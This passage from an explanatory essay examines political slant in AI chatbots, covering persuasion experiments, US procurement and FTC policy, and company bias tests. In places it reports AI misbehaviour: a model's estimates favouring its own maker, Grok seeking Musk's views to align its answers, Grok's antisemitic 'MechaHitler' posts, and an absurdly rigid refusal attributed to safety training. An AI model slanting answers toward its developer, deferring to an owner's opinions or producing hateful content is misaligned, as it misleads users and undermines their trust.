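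Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training, more than the original text, produces the partisan slant. This can be true even though Ceron and colleagues found that the base model of Olmo 3 already matched its training documents closely. A correlation across issues measures whether a model leans further left on the same issues as its training text does, and it wouldn't change if post-training moved the model the same distance left on every issue. So post-training could determine how far left the model leans overall, even if the text determines on which issues it leans further left.

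Although developers control post-training, similar methods applied to similar examples are a more likely explanation for this finding than a deliberate slant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models, made by an Emirati institute, an American company and a Chinese company, and it is hard to see why all three would want their products to agree with strong Democrats. Raters may share political views, or they may reward a considerate tone that happens to be more common in liberal writing. Nobody has yet shown which part of post-training is responsible, and Potter and colleagues say they could not identify it.

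In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues found that even training for truth can produce a political slant. They studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can steer a chatbot towards high-scoring ones in post-training. They used standard datasets to train reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. Given pairs of opposing political statements, these models tended to score the left-leaning one higher. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further.

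The slant has at least two possible explanations. The collections may contain more right-wing errors than left-wing ones, or the models may have learned to associate a careful, factual style with the left. Either way, the slant would be a by-product, because the developer was aiming for accuracy. If some of the preferred statements are better supported by evidence, part of the apparent slant is accuracy. That defence works for climate science, but not for a question like whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, where the disagreement is largely about values.

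### Whether a leaning chatbot changes minds

In most of the large experiments on AI and political opinion, researchers tell the model to persuade. These experiments measure what somebody could do with a chatbot on purpose, so they can't settle whether an accidental slant does any harm.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

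They also found that two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because of their post-training. OpenAI probably did not update the model to sway British voters, so persuasive power can be a by-product. In the same study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. During national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. The effects on voters' preferences were larger than those typical of video advertisements, and roughly a third of the effect lasted for more than a month, according to a summary of the paper. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants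 knew the AI would try to persuade them. It also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that gaps in models' knowledge can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models are instructed to be truthful. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also instructed models to persuade, this time on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants.

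Potter and colleagues ran an early test of models that lean towards a candidate without being instructed to persuade anyone. They recruited 935 registered American voters while Biden was still running against Trump. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts without a chatbot. All three models favoured Biden in what they wrote. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the chat or writing task.

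The average for Biden among those who talked to a chatbot rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the control group, the estimated effect was 1.5 points for Llama 3, 1.7 for Claude 3 and 2.3 for GPT-4, each with a standard error of about 0.7. Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. That figure makes the change look larger than it was because it counts everyone above 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved to 51 added a whole vote.

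It's also unclear whether the slant caused the change. GPT-4 favoured Biden the least of the three models but had the largest estimated effect, though the differences between models are within the margin of error. The results fit the slant better among participants who began exactly undecided. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, moved them to 57.0 points for Biden and Claude 3 to 52.6, while GPT-4 had no significant effect. Trump supporters moved more after talking to Claude 3 or GPT-4 than to Llama 3, and some said an openly left-wing chatbot had put them off. Potter and colleagues describe the influence as unintended, although Phan and colleagues cite their experiment as showing that AIs "frequently manipulate users' opinions".

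Aldahoul and colleagues ran a more direct comparison with 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered one proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned the participant to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation. In some conversations, the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. In others, they used a model with a known leaning on the topic and told it only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

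Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). Telling a model to argue for a side added 10.6 points. The study's headline figure of 3.5 points pools both groups, and the effect comes from the models told to argue, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of ordinary chatbots.

This is the better of the two experiments for judging an unintended slant, because the researchers registered their predictions in advance and compared instructed and uninstructed models directly. But its margin of error means that "no detectable effect" could still be an effect of up to about 1.4 percentage points, judging by how the study's other results convert to percentage points. The measure was also coarse, because it missed any weakening of support for a proposal that stopped short of opposition. Potter and colleagues' 100-point division would register that change.

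Only 50% of the conversations with uninstructed models ended on the side that the model had favoured in the survey, compared with 60% for instructed models. The slant that the researchers measured with survey questions may hardly have appeared in the conversations. If so, the experiment shows that these models are fairly even-handed in a short chat, but not how people would respond to a chatbot whose slant did appear.

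Together, the two experiments suggest that one conversation with a chatbot that has a slant but no instructions to persuade moves opinion by between zero and about two points. A chatbot told to persuade can move opinion much more.

### How a small effect adds up

A small effect can matter if it always goes the same way. Imagine, purely for illustration, that ten million voters each have one political conversation with a chatbot that favours party A over party B, and that each becomes one percentage point more likely to vote for A instead of B. Party A can then expect this many extra votes:

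10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

Now suppose the chatbot has no slant but is noisy, and pushes each voter one point in a random direction. The pushes nearly cancel, and the typical net effect is only 0.01 × √10,000,000, or about 32 votes. Each voter gets a push of the same size in both cases, and no single voter could tell the difference.

The one-point figure is an assumption consistent with both experiments, but not established by them. If the true effect is zero, the total is also zero. Not every changed vote is harmful, since people sometimes change their minds because they have learned something true. The harmful changes are those that a fuller or more accurate answer would not have produced, and neither experiment measures them separately.

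Effects also fade. If 36% of the change lasted a month, as in the lower of Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates, 36,000 of the 100,000 votes would remain. But that rate comes from models that were trying to persuade. Potter and colleagues did no follow-up, and Aldahoul and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversations, so nobody knows how long a chatbot's influence lasts when it leans without trying to persuade. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade, but they point out that people return to the same chatbot repeatedly, which could renew the effect.

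Ten million political conversations may also be too high an estimate. Schaul cites a survey from March 2026 in which few Americans used AI directly to understand politics, although nearly half occasionally used it for news. With one million voters instead of ten, the total after a month falls to 3,600 votes, which would matter only in a very close election. However, people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics may be easier to influence than paid volunteers in an experiment, because they probably trust AI more. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, participants who were more excited than worried about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, compared with 1.0 for the rest.

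Across a whole country, the slants of different chatbots, or of one chatbot on different issues, could partly offset each other. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. A user who asks only about policing would get no offset, and one who asks about both policing and healthcare could get a lopsided answer each time from a model that looks moderate on average.

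To offset each other, slants must also be similar in size on both sides, and the current ones are far from balanced. Across all the models and issues that Aldahoul and colleagues surveyed, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

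## What United States policy does when it treats slant as deliberate

Since July 2025, the United States government has mostly described the leftward slant of chatbots as something their developers put there. Its rules are less consistent, since some apply only when a developer meant to produce a slant and others apply to any slanted answer, whatever the cause.

### Executive Order 14319

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers followed two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

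The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies to find its way into AI. It gives three examples, without naming a company:

- Users who asked one model for pictures of Vikings, the Founding Fathers or the Pope got people of a different race or sex.
- Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races.
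- A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" somebody even if this was necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order names a cause only for the pictures of historical figures, saying that the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". This is evidently the Gemini case, in which Google admitted tuning for variety but denied intending to falsify history. For the other two examples, the order describes only the outputs. The answer about the apocalypse could easily be a by-product of safety training, since a model that has learned never to insult a group may apply that rule even in an absurd situation its trainers didn't consider.

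A false answer violates the truth-seeking principle, whatever caused it. The principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The neutrality principle mixes results with intent. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which describes a result. They must also "not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". The word "manipulate" usually implies an aim, but the order applies it to models without explaining what that would mean. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

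The ban on intentional encoding does not cover unintended slant, such as a liberal lean that a model picked up from its raters and that nobody at the company wanted. The ban also allows a deliberate slant that the user can see, and under the order, vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Gab could argue that its conservative model Arya complies as long as Gab publishes the model's instructions, although an agency could reply that Arya is hardly a nonpartisan tool.

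An agency can't tell from the order whether it may buy a model with an unintended slant. The phrase "intentionally encode" suggests that it may, although the word "neutral" suggests otherwise. The order also requires the government's guidance to account for technical limitations, and a vendor could say that its slant is one. The ambiguity matters because a vendor that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time must pay to decommission its model.

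### The budget office's memo

On December 11, 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued instructions to agencies in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI", so the neutrality principle no longer singles out one side's ideas.

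When an agency asks for bids, it must request at least four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data (often called a model card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this, so they can meet the minimum with little extra work, but the agency learns little about slant from it.

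An agency that wants more assurance may ask about:

- steps in training that affect whether answers are factual
- system prompts, especially on how the model should respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that filters block
- training done outside the United States, and changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one
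- the vendor's tests for bias, with their methods and results, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- changes that a reseller has made to another company's model.

These disclosures could help establish what caused a slant. The Oversight Board could not determine from outside why chatbots refuse to mock some governments but not others. A vendor's list of changes made for foreign governments would be relevant evidence. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

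Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies and set up a process for employees to report outputs that violate the principles. An employee usually sees only one answer, so these reports are mainly useful as leads for systematic tests, which the memo doesn't require agencies to run.

The order's termination rule is milder than its language about manipulation. Agencies must write the requirements into contracts so that they can terminate a vendor that "refuses to take corrective action". A vendor that corrects a slant can keep its contract whether or not the slant was deliberate, and the agency does not have to prove intent.

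The memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also doesn't cover AI that contractors happen to use for their own administration. Models under a free open-source license need only a check before use. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memo expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

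### The Energy Department's contract clause

Agencies have to turn the principles into contract terms, and the wording can change what counts as a violation. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, repeats the order's ban on intentional encoding in its definitions. But the clause contractors must accept defines neutrality by results. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint. The clause uses "intentionally" only in a ban on partisan framing in answers to general informational questions.

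Under this clause, an unintended slant is a breach. Contractors must test for systematic bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. They must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect the system's neutrality. If the department finds a material case of systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, or end the contract.

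A clause based on results lets the department demand a correction without risking a false accusation of manipulation. But no model could comply with it literally. A chatbot that says vaccines don't cause autism disfavors a viewpoint, and the truth-seeking principle requires it to do so. The clause also sets no threshold for how large a slant must be to breach it. Every commercial model in Phan and colleagues' test had an uneven tone, so officials could find almost any product in breach or none, depending on how strict they were, which gives them room to punish vendors they dislike.

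The clause covers only contracts in which AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying. For now, it doesn't apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

A federal acquisition rule proposed in June 2026 may extend a similar clause to the whole government. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes the proposed rule, which, like the order, requires a neutral, nonpartisan tool and forbids contractors to "intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs. The quoted text lacks the order's exception for judgments that the user requests or can readily see, so a contractor that openly sells a conservative or progressive model could be in breach.

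### The FTC's proposed statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that goes beyond federal purchases. On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a draft policy statement about companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The commissioners approved the request 2–0. In Executive Order 14365, signed on the same day as Vought's memo, Trump had told the agency to issue such a statement.

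The draft relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company's representation, omission or practice is normally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it could affect what the consumer does.

PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the draft starts with advertising claims, citing Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC reasons that such claims lead consumers to expect the best answer the technology allows, so a company that secretly steers its system towards something else is likely to deceive them. It gives the example of a developer that trains a model to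 correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts.

A company can avoid the charge by disclosing what its model puts ahead of accuracy. A line buried in the terms of service probably won't be enough, and a single notice may not be either if later marketing contradicts it.

As evidence that consumers trust AI, the draft says that they accept its answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues trace this figure to a Forbes column about Anthropic research in which 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered. They object that people who don't check may be busy or lazy. A survey asking users whether they expect political neutrality would be better evidence, but the draft doesn't cite one.

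#### How the draft treats unintended slant

The FTC's draft policy statement separates deliberate steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models generate. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the draft attributes hallucinations to limited technology and resources and says they don't violate Section 5 by themselves.

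An unintended slant doesn't fit either description. A company could reward its model for truthfulness and get one that prefers left-leaning statements, as Fulay and colleagues did with their reward models. Nobody would have chosen that result, and the model wouldn't be making up facts.

The draft's wording mostly doesn't cover such a company. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) quotes the draft's test, which is whether a company designed a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". The draft also calls a company's motives "irrelevant", in the sense that steering for profit or to obey a state law is as bad as steering for a political cause, but the company must still have steered the system.

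The FTC is less clear in a footnote quoted by Szóka and colleagues. It objects to "undisclosed ideological biases" that contradict a company's claims of accuracy and neutrality, but a bias can contradict those claims without anyone planning it. The FTC admits that the line "may be difficult to draw". The only case it clearly puts on the wrong side is forcing a system to rank a single ideological objective above everything else, which is again deliberate.

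A company that misdescribed its product could still get into trouble over an unintended slant, because none of the three elements of deception requires that the company wanted the slant. Arnold & Porter note that misstating how often a model hallucinates may be deceptive even though the hallucinations are not. By the same reasoning, a company whose own tests revealed a slant would take a risk by continuing to advertise its chatbot as neutral.

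The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and comments closed on July 31. The official record still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and it appears to have remained one in early December 2026. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, because a policy statement only explains how the agency intends to apply existing law.

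#### The conflict with Colorado

The FTC's main example of pressure to distort answers is Colorado's original AI Act, a state law against discrimination. The act imposed broad duties on companies to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, which means disadvantaging one group more than another, even unintentionally. The FTC fears that a company would quietly make its answers less accurate to avoid liability.

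According to PPC Land, xAI sued over that version of the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. Three days later, a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. Before the draft appeared, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with rules on disclosure and consumer rights that take effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

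The draft reasonably argues that federal law overrides a state law that forces a company to deceive its customers, but it also says that disclosure can prevent deception. Companies can therefore obey both governments unless Colorado forbids them to disclose what they have done, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* identifies disclosure as a way to do so. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could fall back on arguing that the state law is an obstacle to the purpose of federal law because it makes hidden distortion more likely. No court has ruled on either argument.

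### Missouri's inquiry

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, had already tried a similar consumer protection theory in July 2025 with much weaker evidence. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers on Trump. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records of any effort to suppress information in order to produce a deliberately curated answer.

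The rankings were poor evidence of such an effort, because they came from a single question that calls for a judgement and has no agreed answer. Three rival companies could each have decided to disparage Trump, but models trained on much of the same web text could also produce the same ranking without anyone intending it. Microsoft also received a letter, although its Copilot had declined to rank the presidents.

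Asking for records was not unreasonable in itself, because they would show a company's intention. But Bailey was wrong to treat the chatbots' answers as propaganda before seeing any records. His request was also very broad. Developers constantly filter, weight and exclude text, so almost any document about how they train a model could count as evidence of curation.

### The case for these measures

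The best reason for federal rules is that the slant is real. It showed up in answers to ordinary political questions, and people in both parties perceive it. A government that has to serve everyone shouldn't buy a tool that favours one party. An unhappy private user can switch to another chatbot, but someone who gets a letter an agency drafted with AI can't choose a different agency.

The rules protect more than conservatives, because once Vought had removed the reference to DEI, the neutrality principle also applied to a chatbot whose owner had pushed it to the right. The Energy Department's advance notice requirement would help in a case like Grok's, where changes to the system prompt altered political answers within days. It would not reveal an unauthorized change that the company itself had missed, but a company that risks losing payment has a reason to control who can edit its prompts.

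The FTC is also right on the basic point that a company cheats its customers when it promises independent answers and secretly orders biased ones. Sayyed (2026), in comments that TechFreedom published separately from those of Szóka and colleagues, agrees with the FTC that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. ICLE, a law and economics research center, supports the FTC's preference for uniform federal policy, which it thinks may protect consumers better than a patchwork of state rules.

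Szóka and colleagues reply that the market can deal with slant because users can compare chatbots and judge for themselves. They could, but few will ask several chatbots hundreds of paired questions, and a handful of answers wouldn't tell them much. Disclosing test results would give users information they can't easily get on their own.

### What the critics say

ZwillGen, a law firm, argues that the FTC wrongly assumes in its draft that a model would give accurate and neutral answers if developers left it alone. An untuned model reproduces patterns in its training text, and developers have to work to make it accurate. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong,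 so it is hard to say which company produced a "worse output".

The same problem affects hallucinations, which the draft treats as a technical limit. Developers choose a model's confidence threshold for answering, and a model tuned to answer more often will be wrong more often. Some false answers therefore result from a design decision, even though nobody intended any particular falsehood.

This criticism is convincing against a rule that requires officials to identify the best answer, but less convincing as an objection to all tests of slant. Paired prompts let investigators compare a chatbot's answers with each other instead of with a perfect answer. If a chatbot writes a warm tribute to one party's senator and a grudging one to a comparable senator from the other party, the difference is visible without a definition of neutrality. An investigator who has a system prompt containing instructions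 for a hidden slant hardly needs a neutral baseline.

Szóka and colleagues object mainly on free speech grounds. They argue that a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech, and that the FTC can't police a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. In 2004 the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, refused to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to do it without evaluating the news itself. In 2024, in a case about social media, the Supreme Court said it was "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance" of private expression.

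Szóka and colleagues also consider most of the advertising too vague to be false. They class Grok's "truth-seeking" as what courts call puffery. In their view, requiring a company to announce that its product doesn't aim for the best answer would be compelled speech. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to respond that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

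The free speech objection is strong when the only evidence is the content of answers, as in Missouri, but weaker when a company's records show that it broke a specific promise. If a company advertised answers independent of its owner while instructing the model to follow the owner's posts, the FTC could compare the promise with the instruction without having to judge the posts.

It is also weaker for federal purchases, since a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to regulate what others say. However, the proposed acquisition rule would require companies to commit to neutrality in order to sell to the government. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC could not then use that commitment as evidence of deceptive advertising, because the government had required it.

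Another weakness of the memo is that vendors largely assess themselves. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes this and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor can choose topics on which its model does well, or a scoring method that measures whether the model helps each side but ignores tone. GPT-5.5 would look far more even-handed by that method than it did when Phan and colleagues graded its tone, and an agency that saw only the better score would be badly misled. The memo lets agencies ask how vendors tested their models, and the Energy Department can also approve the test questions. This protects the department better than an agency that asks only for the minimum.

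Other critics worry about discrimination. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a letter signed with eight other organizations, urges the FTC to withdraw its draft. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also urges withdrawal, and accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to deal with discrimination makes a system less accurate. This overstates the draft, which objects to changes only when they are undisclosed.

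But the FTC's main example of pressure to suppress accuracy is a law against discrimination, and that example is misleading. ZwillGen points to early facial recognition systems, which were trained mostly on white men's faces and worked worse for women and people with darker skin. Better training data made the systems fairer and more accurate. Fairness and accuracy can conflict in other cases, for instance if a company adjusts a lending model's scores only to make approval rates equal. A company reading the draft can't be sure which corrections the FTC would accept without a prominent warning to users, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to make fewer corrections.

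### Where a model's own aims would fit

Both the order and the FTC draft address deliberate distortion by developers and make allowances for technical limits. The FTC draft leaves out the possibility that a model has an aim its developer never intended. The other texts can apply to some of these cases because they also cover results.

The AI bubble experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8's estimates favoured its own maker, is a test case. Suppose the model did this because it had acquired an aim of protecting Anthropic, and that nobody at the company had wanted this.

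Under the FTC draft, Anthropic would not have steered the model, so there would be no deliberate design choice to punish. The answer would not be an ordinary hallucination either, since the model was evidently able to give a different estimate. An official using the draft's two categories would probably file the case under technical limits and might then falsely dismiss it as harmless. If Anthropic knew about the problem and advertised impartial financial advice anyway, the FTC could act against the advertising.

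The order's truth-seeking principle would cover a chatbot's favouritism towards a company, because it requires objectivity whatever the cause. The ban on manipulated responses refers to what the model does, but it protects only against "ideological dogmas", and such favouritism is hardly one. The tests that the memo suggests use political topics, so they would probably miss it.

| Provision | What triggers it | Unintended by-product | Model's own aim |
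| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order: truth-seeking | Untruthful or unobjective answers | Covered if it distorts facts | Covered if it distorts facts |
| Order: "neutral" tools that don't "manipulate" | Answers that favour an ideology | Unclear | Unclear, and only if ideological |
| Order: no intentional encoding | A developer's intention | Not covered | Not covered |
| Energy Department: neutrality clause | A systematic lean in default answers | Covered | Covered if it favours a party, ideology or viewpoint |
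| FTC draft | Undisclosed steering by a company | Mostly not covered | No clear place |

Even where a provision covers such a slant, it requires only a correction. Neither the memo nor the Energy Department's clause requires anyone to find out why the slant arose. That is reasonable when the slant is an ordinary by-product, but a contractor could adjust a model's answers, pass the next test and never learn that the slant was deliberate.

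### Documented and predicted costs

The documented burdens so far are mostly administrative. Agencies have had to rewrite their procurement policies, and contractors covered by the Energy Department's clause must pay for tests, documentation, yearly checks and corrections. The four companies that received Bailey's letters faced a broad demand for records based on one question about presidents.

Most of the harm critics describe is still a prediction. Arnold & Porter expect that any perceived bias could prompt an FTC inquiry, and that a business which adapts another company's model could face enforcement over features it can't control. Szóka and colleagues foresee unconstitutional policing of speech, and the National Consumer Law Center foresees weaker compliance with discrimination law. These are reasonable inferences from vague wording, but none of the three names a company that has changed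 a model because of the draft. Contract documents can't show whether political pressure also changes how companies test and train their models.

Colorado replaced its law before the FTC published its draft. The lawsuit, the Justice Department's intervention and Trump's December order are more likely to have influenced the change, and they rested partly on other arguments, including the claim that the original law compelled companies to discriminate.

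The benefits are no better documented. Neither Vought's memo nor the Energy Department's letter reports a model that became more even-handed because of the order. Agencies could test whether a correction worked by running the same paired prompts before and after the vendor made it and publishing both sets of results. They would not need to decide whether anyone had intended the slant.

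## What accusations of bias do to measurement, correction and warnings

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025, less than four months after Executive Order 14319. Anthropic was under particular pressure because David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused it of pushing liberal ideology, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*. Both companies had a commercial reason to look neutral, and their tests measure the kind of bias that critics had complained about.

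### How the companies test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, which the company took from American party platforms and cultural disputes such as gender roles. Each topic has five questions, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. In the neutral question on immigration, the user asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the angry conservative one, the user calls immigration an invasion and asks why the military isn't at the border.

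GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view, for example with scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and angry liberal questions had a stronger effect than angry conservative ones. A model that amplified every user's politics equally would score badly without favouring either side, so the score doesn't directly measure slant.

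OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT answers and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. But that figure includes all kinds of answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of all answers were political, for instance, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased.

Anthropic's test comes closer to measuring slant because it compares answers to opposing requests. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks that include writing persuasive essays and funny stories, and weighing evidence. A model counts as even-handed if it helps both sides with similar depth and strength of evidence. Anthropic ran some models with their makers' system prompts and others without.

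| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the result. Claude's lead of five or six points over GPT-5 may therefore come from the instructions more than from the model.

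Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, which looks like a conflict of interest. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of pairs in a subsample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was neutral and pleasant but didn't do what the user had asked.

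Anthropic has kept reporting even-handedness scores. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and says that three outside organisations are helping to review how Claude handles free expression, including political conversations. In a later system card, a document describing a model's test results, Anthropic reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions the company's bias test but gives no new scores, even in an update from October 20, two weeks before the midterm elections.

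A high score on such a test doesn't rule out the uneven tone that Phan and colleagues measured in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic warned that other measures of political bias "might show quite different results".

### Slants that a left–right test can miss

Both tests concentrate on American politics, and comparing a chatbot's answers to the two sides of a dispute can't reveal a slant that appears equally in both. If a chatbot told both liberals and conservatives that AI companies need no new regulation, it would get a perfect score for treating them equally. A pair of prompts for and against regulation could reveal the slant, but only if the tester thought to include it. Neither company's political bias test has a separate score for AI policy or for favouritism towards the developer.

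Chatbots do sometimes favour their developers, as Finke and Casper found. xAI has acknowledged a form of this in Grok 4. According to a company statement that Willison published, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. That habit might show up as a partisan slant on abortion, but it would not on questions about xAI's products, where users would have more reason to worry about it.

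It is harder to show that accusations of left-wing bias caused this gap. Companies might have tested for favouritism towards themselves even less if nobody had accused them of anything. Researchers have also continued to study other slants, as both Finke and Casper, and the Oversight Board, did in 2026. The accusations probably influenced which test the companies published first, but there is no good evidence that they took resources away from another test.

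Political pressure may also have produced tests that would not otherwise exist. The timing fits this but doesn't establish it. OpenAI says its test took months of work, which could have started before or after the July order. Anthropic had trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024 and had reported on political bias with each model since February 2025. Roytburg's article originally got this history wrong, and Fortune corrected it. In November 2025, Anthropic added an automated version and a comparison with competitors, and released the test to the public.

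The public release has been the most useful part, because outsiders can now run the test on models that Anthropic never examined. The 53% that Phan and colleagues reported for Grok 4.3 came from this test, whereas Grok 4 had scored 96% when Anthropic ran it. Different settings may explain some of that gap, but it is large enough that xAI should investigate.

### Grok in July 2025

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". In June he asked X users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", and some suggested Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt, instructing Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from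 the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched it off on X that afternoon. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

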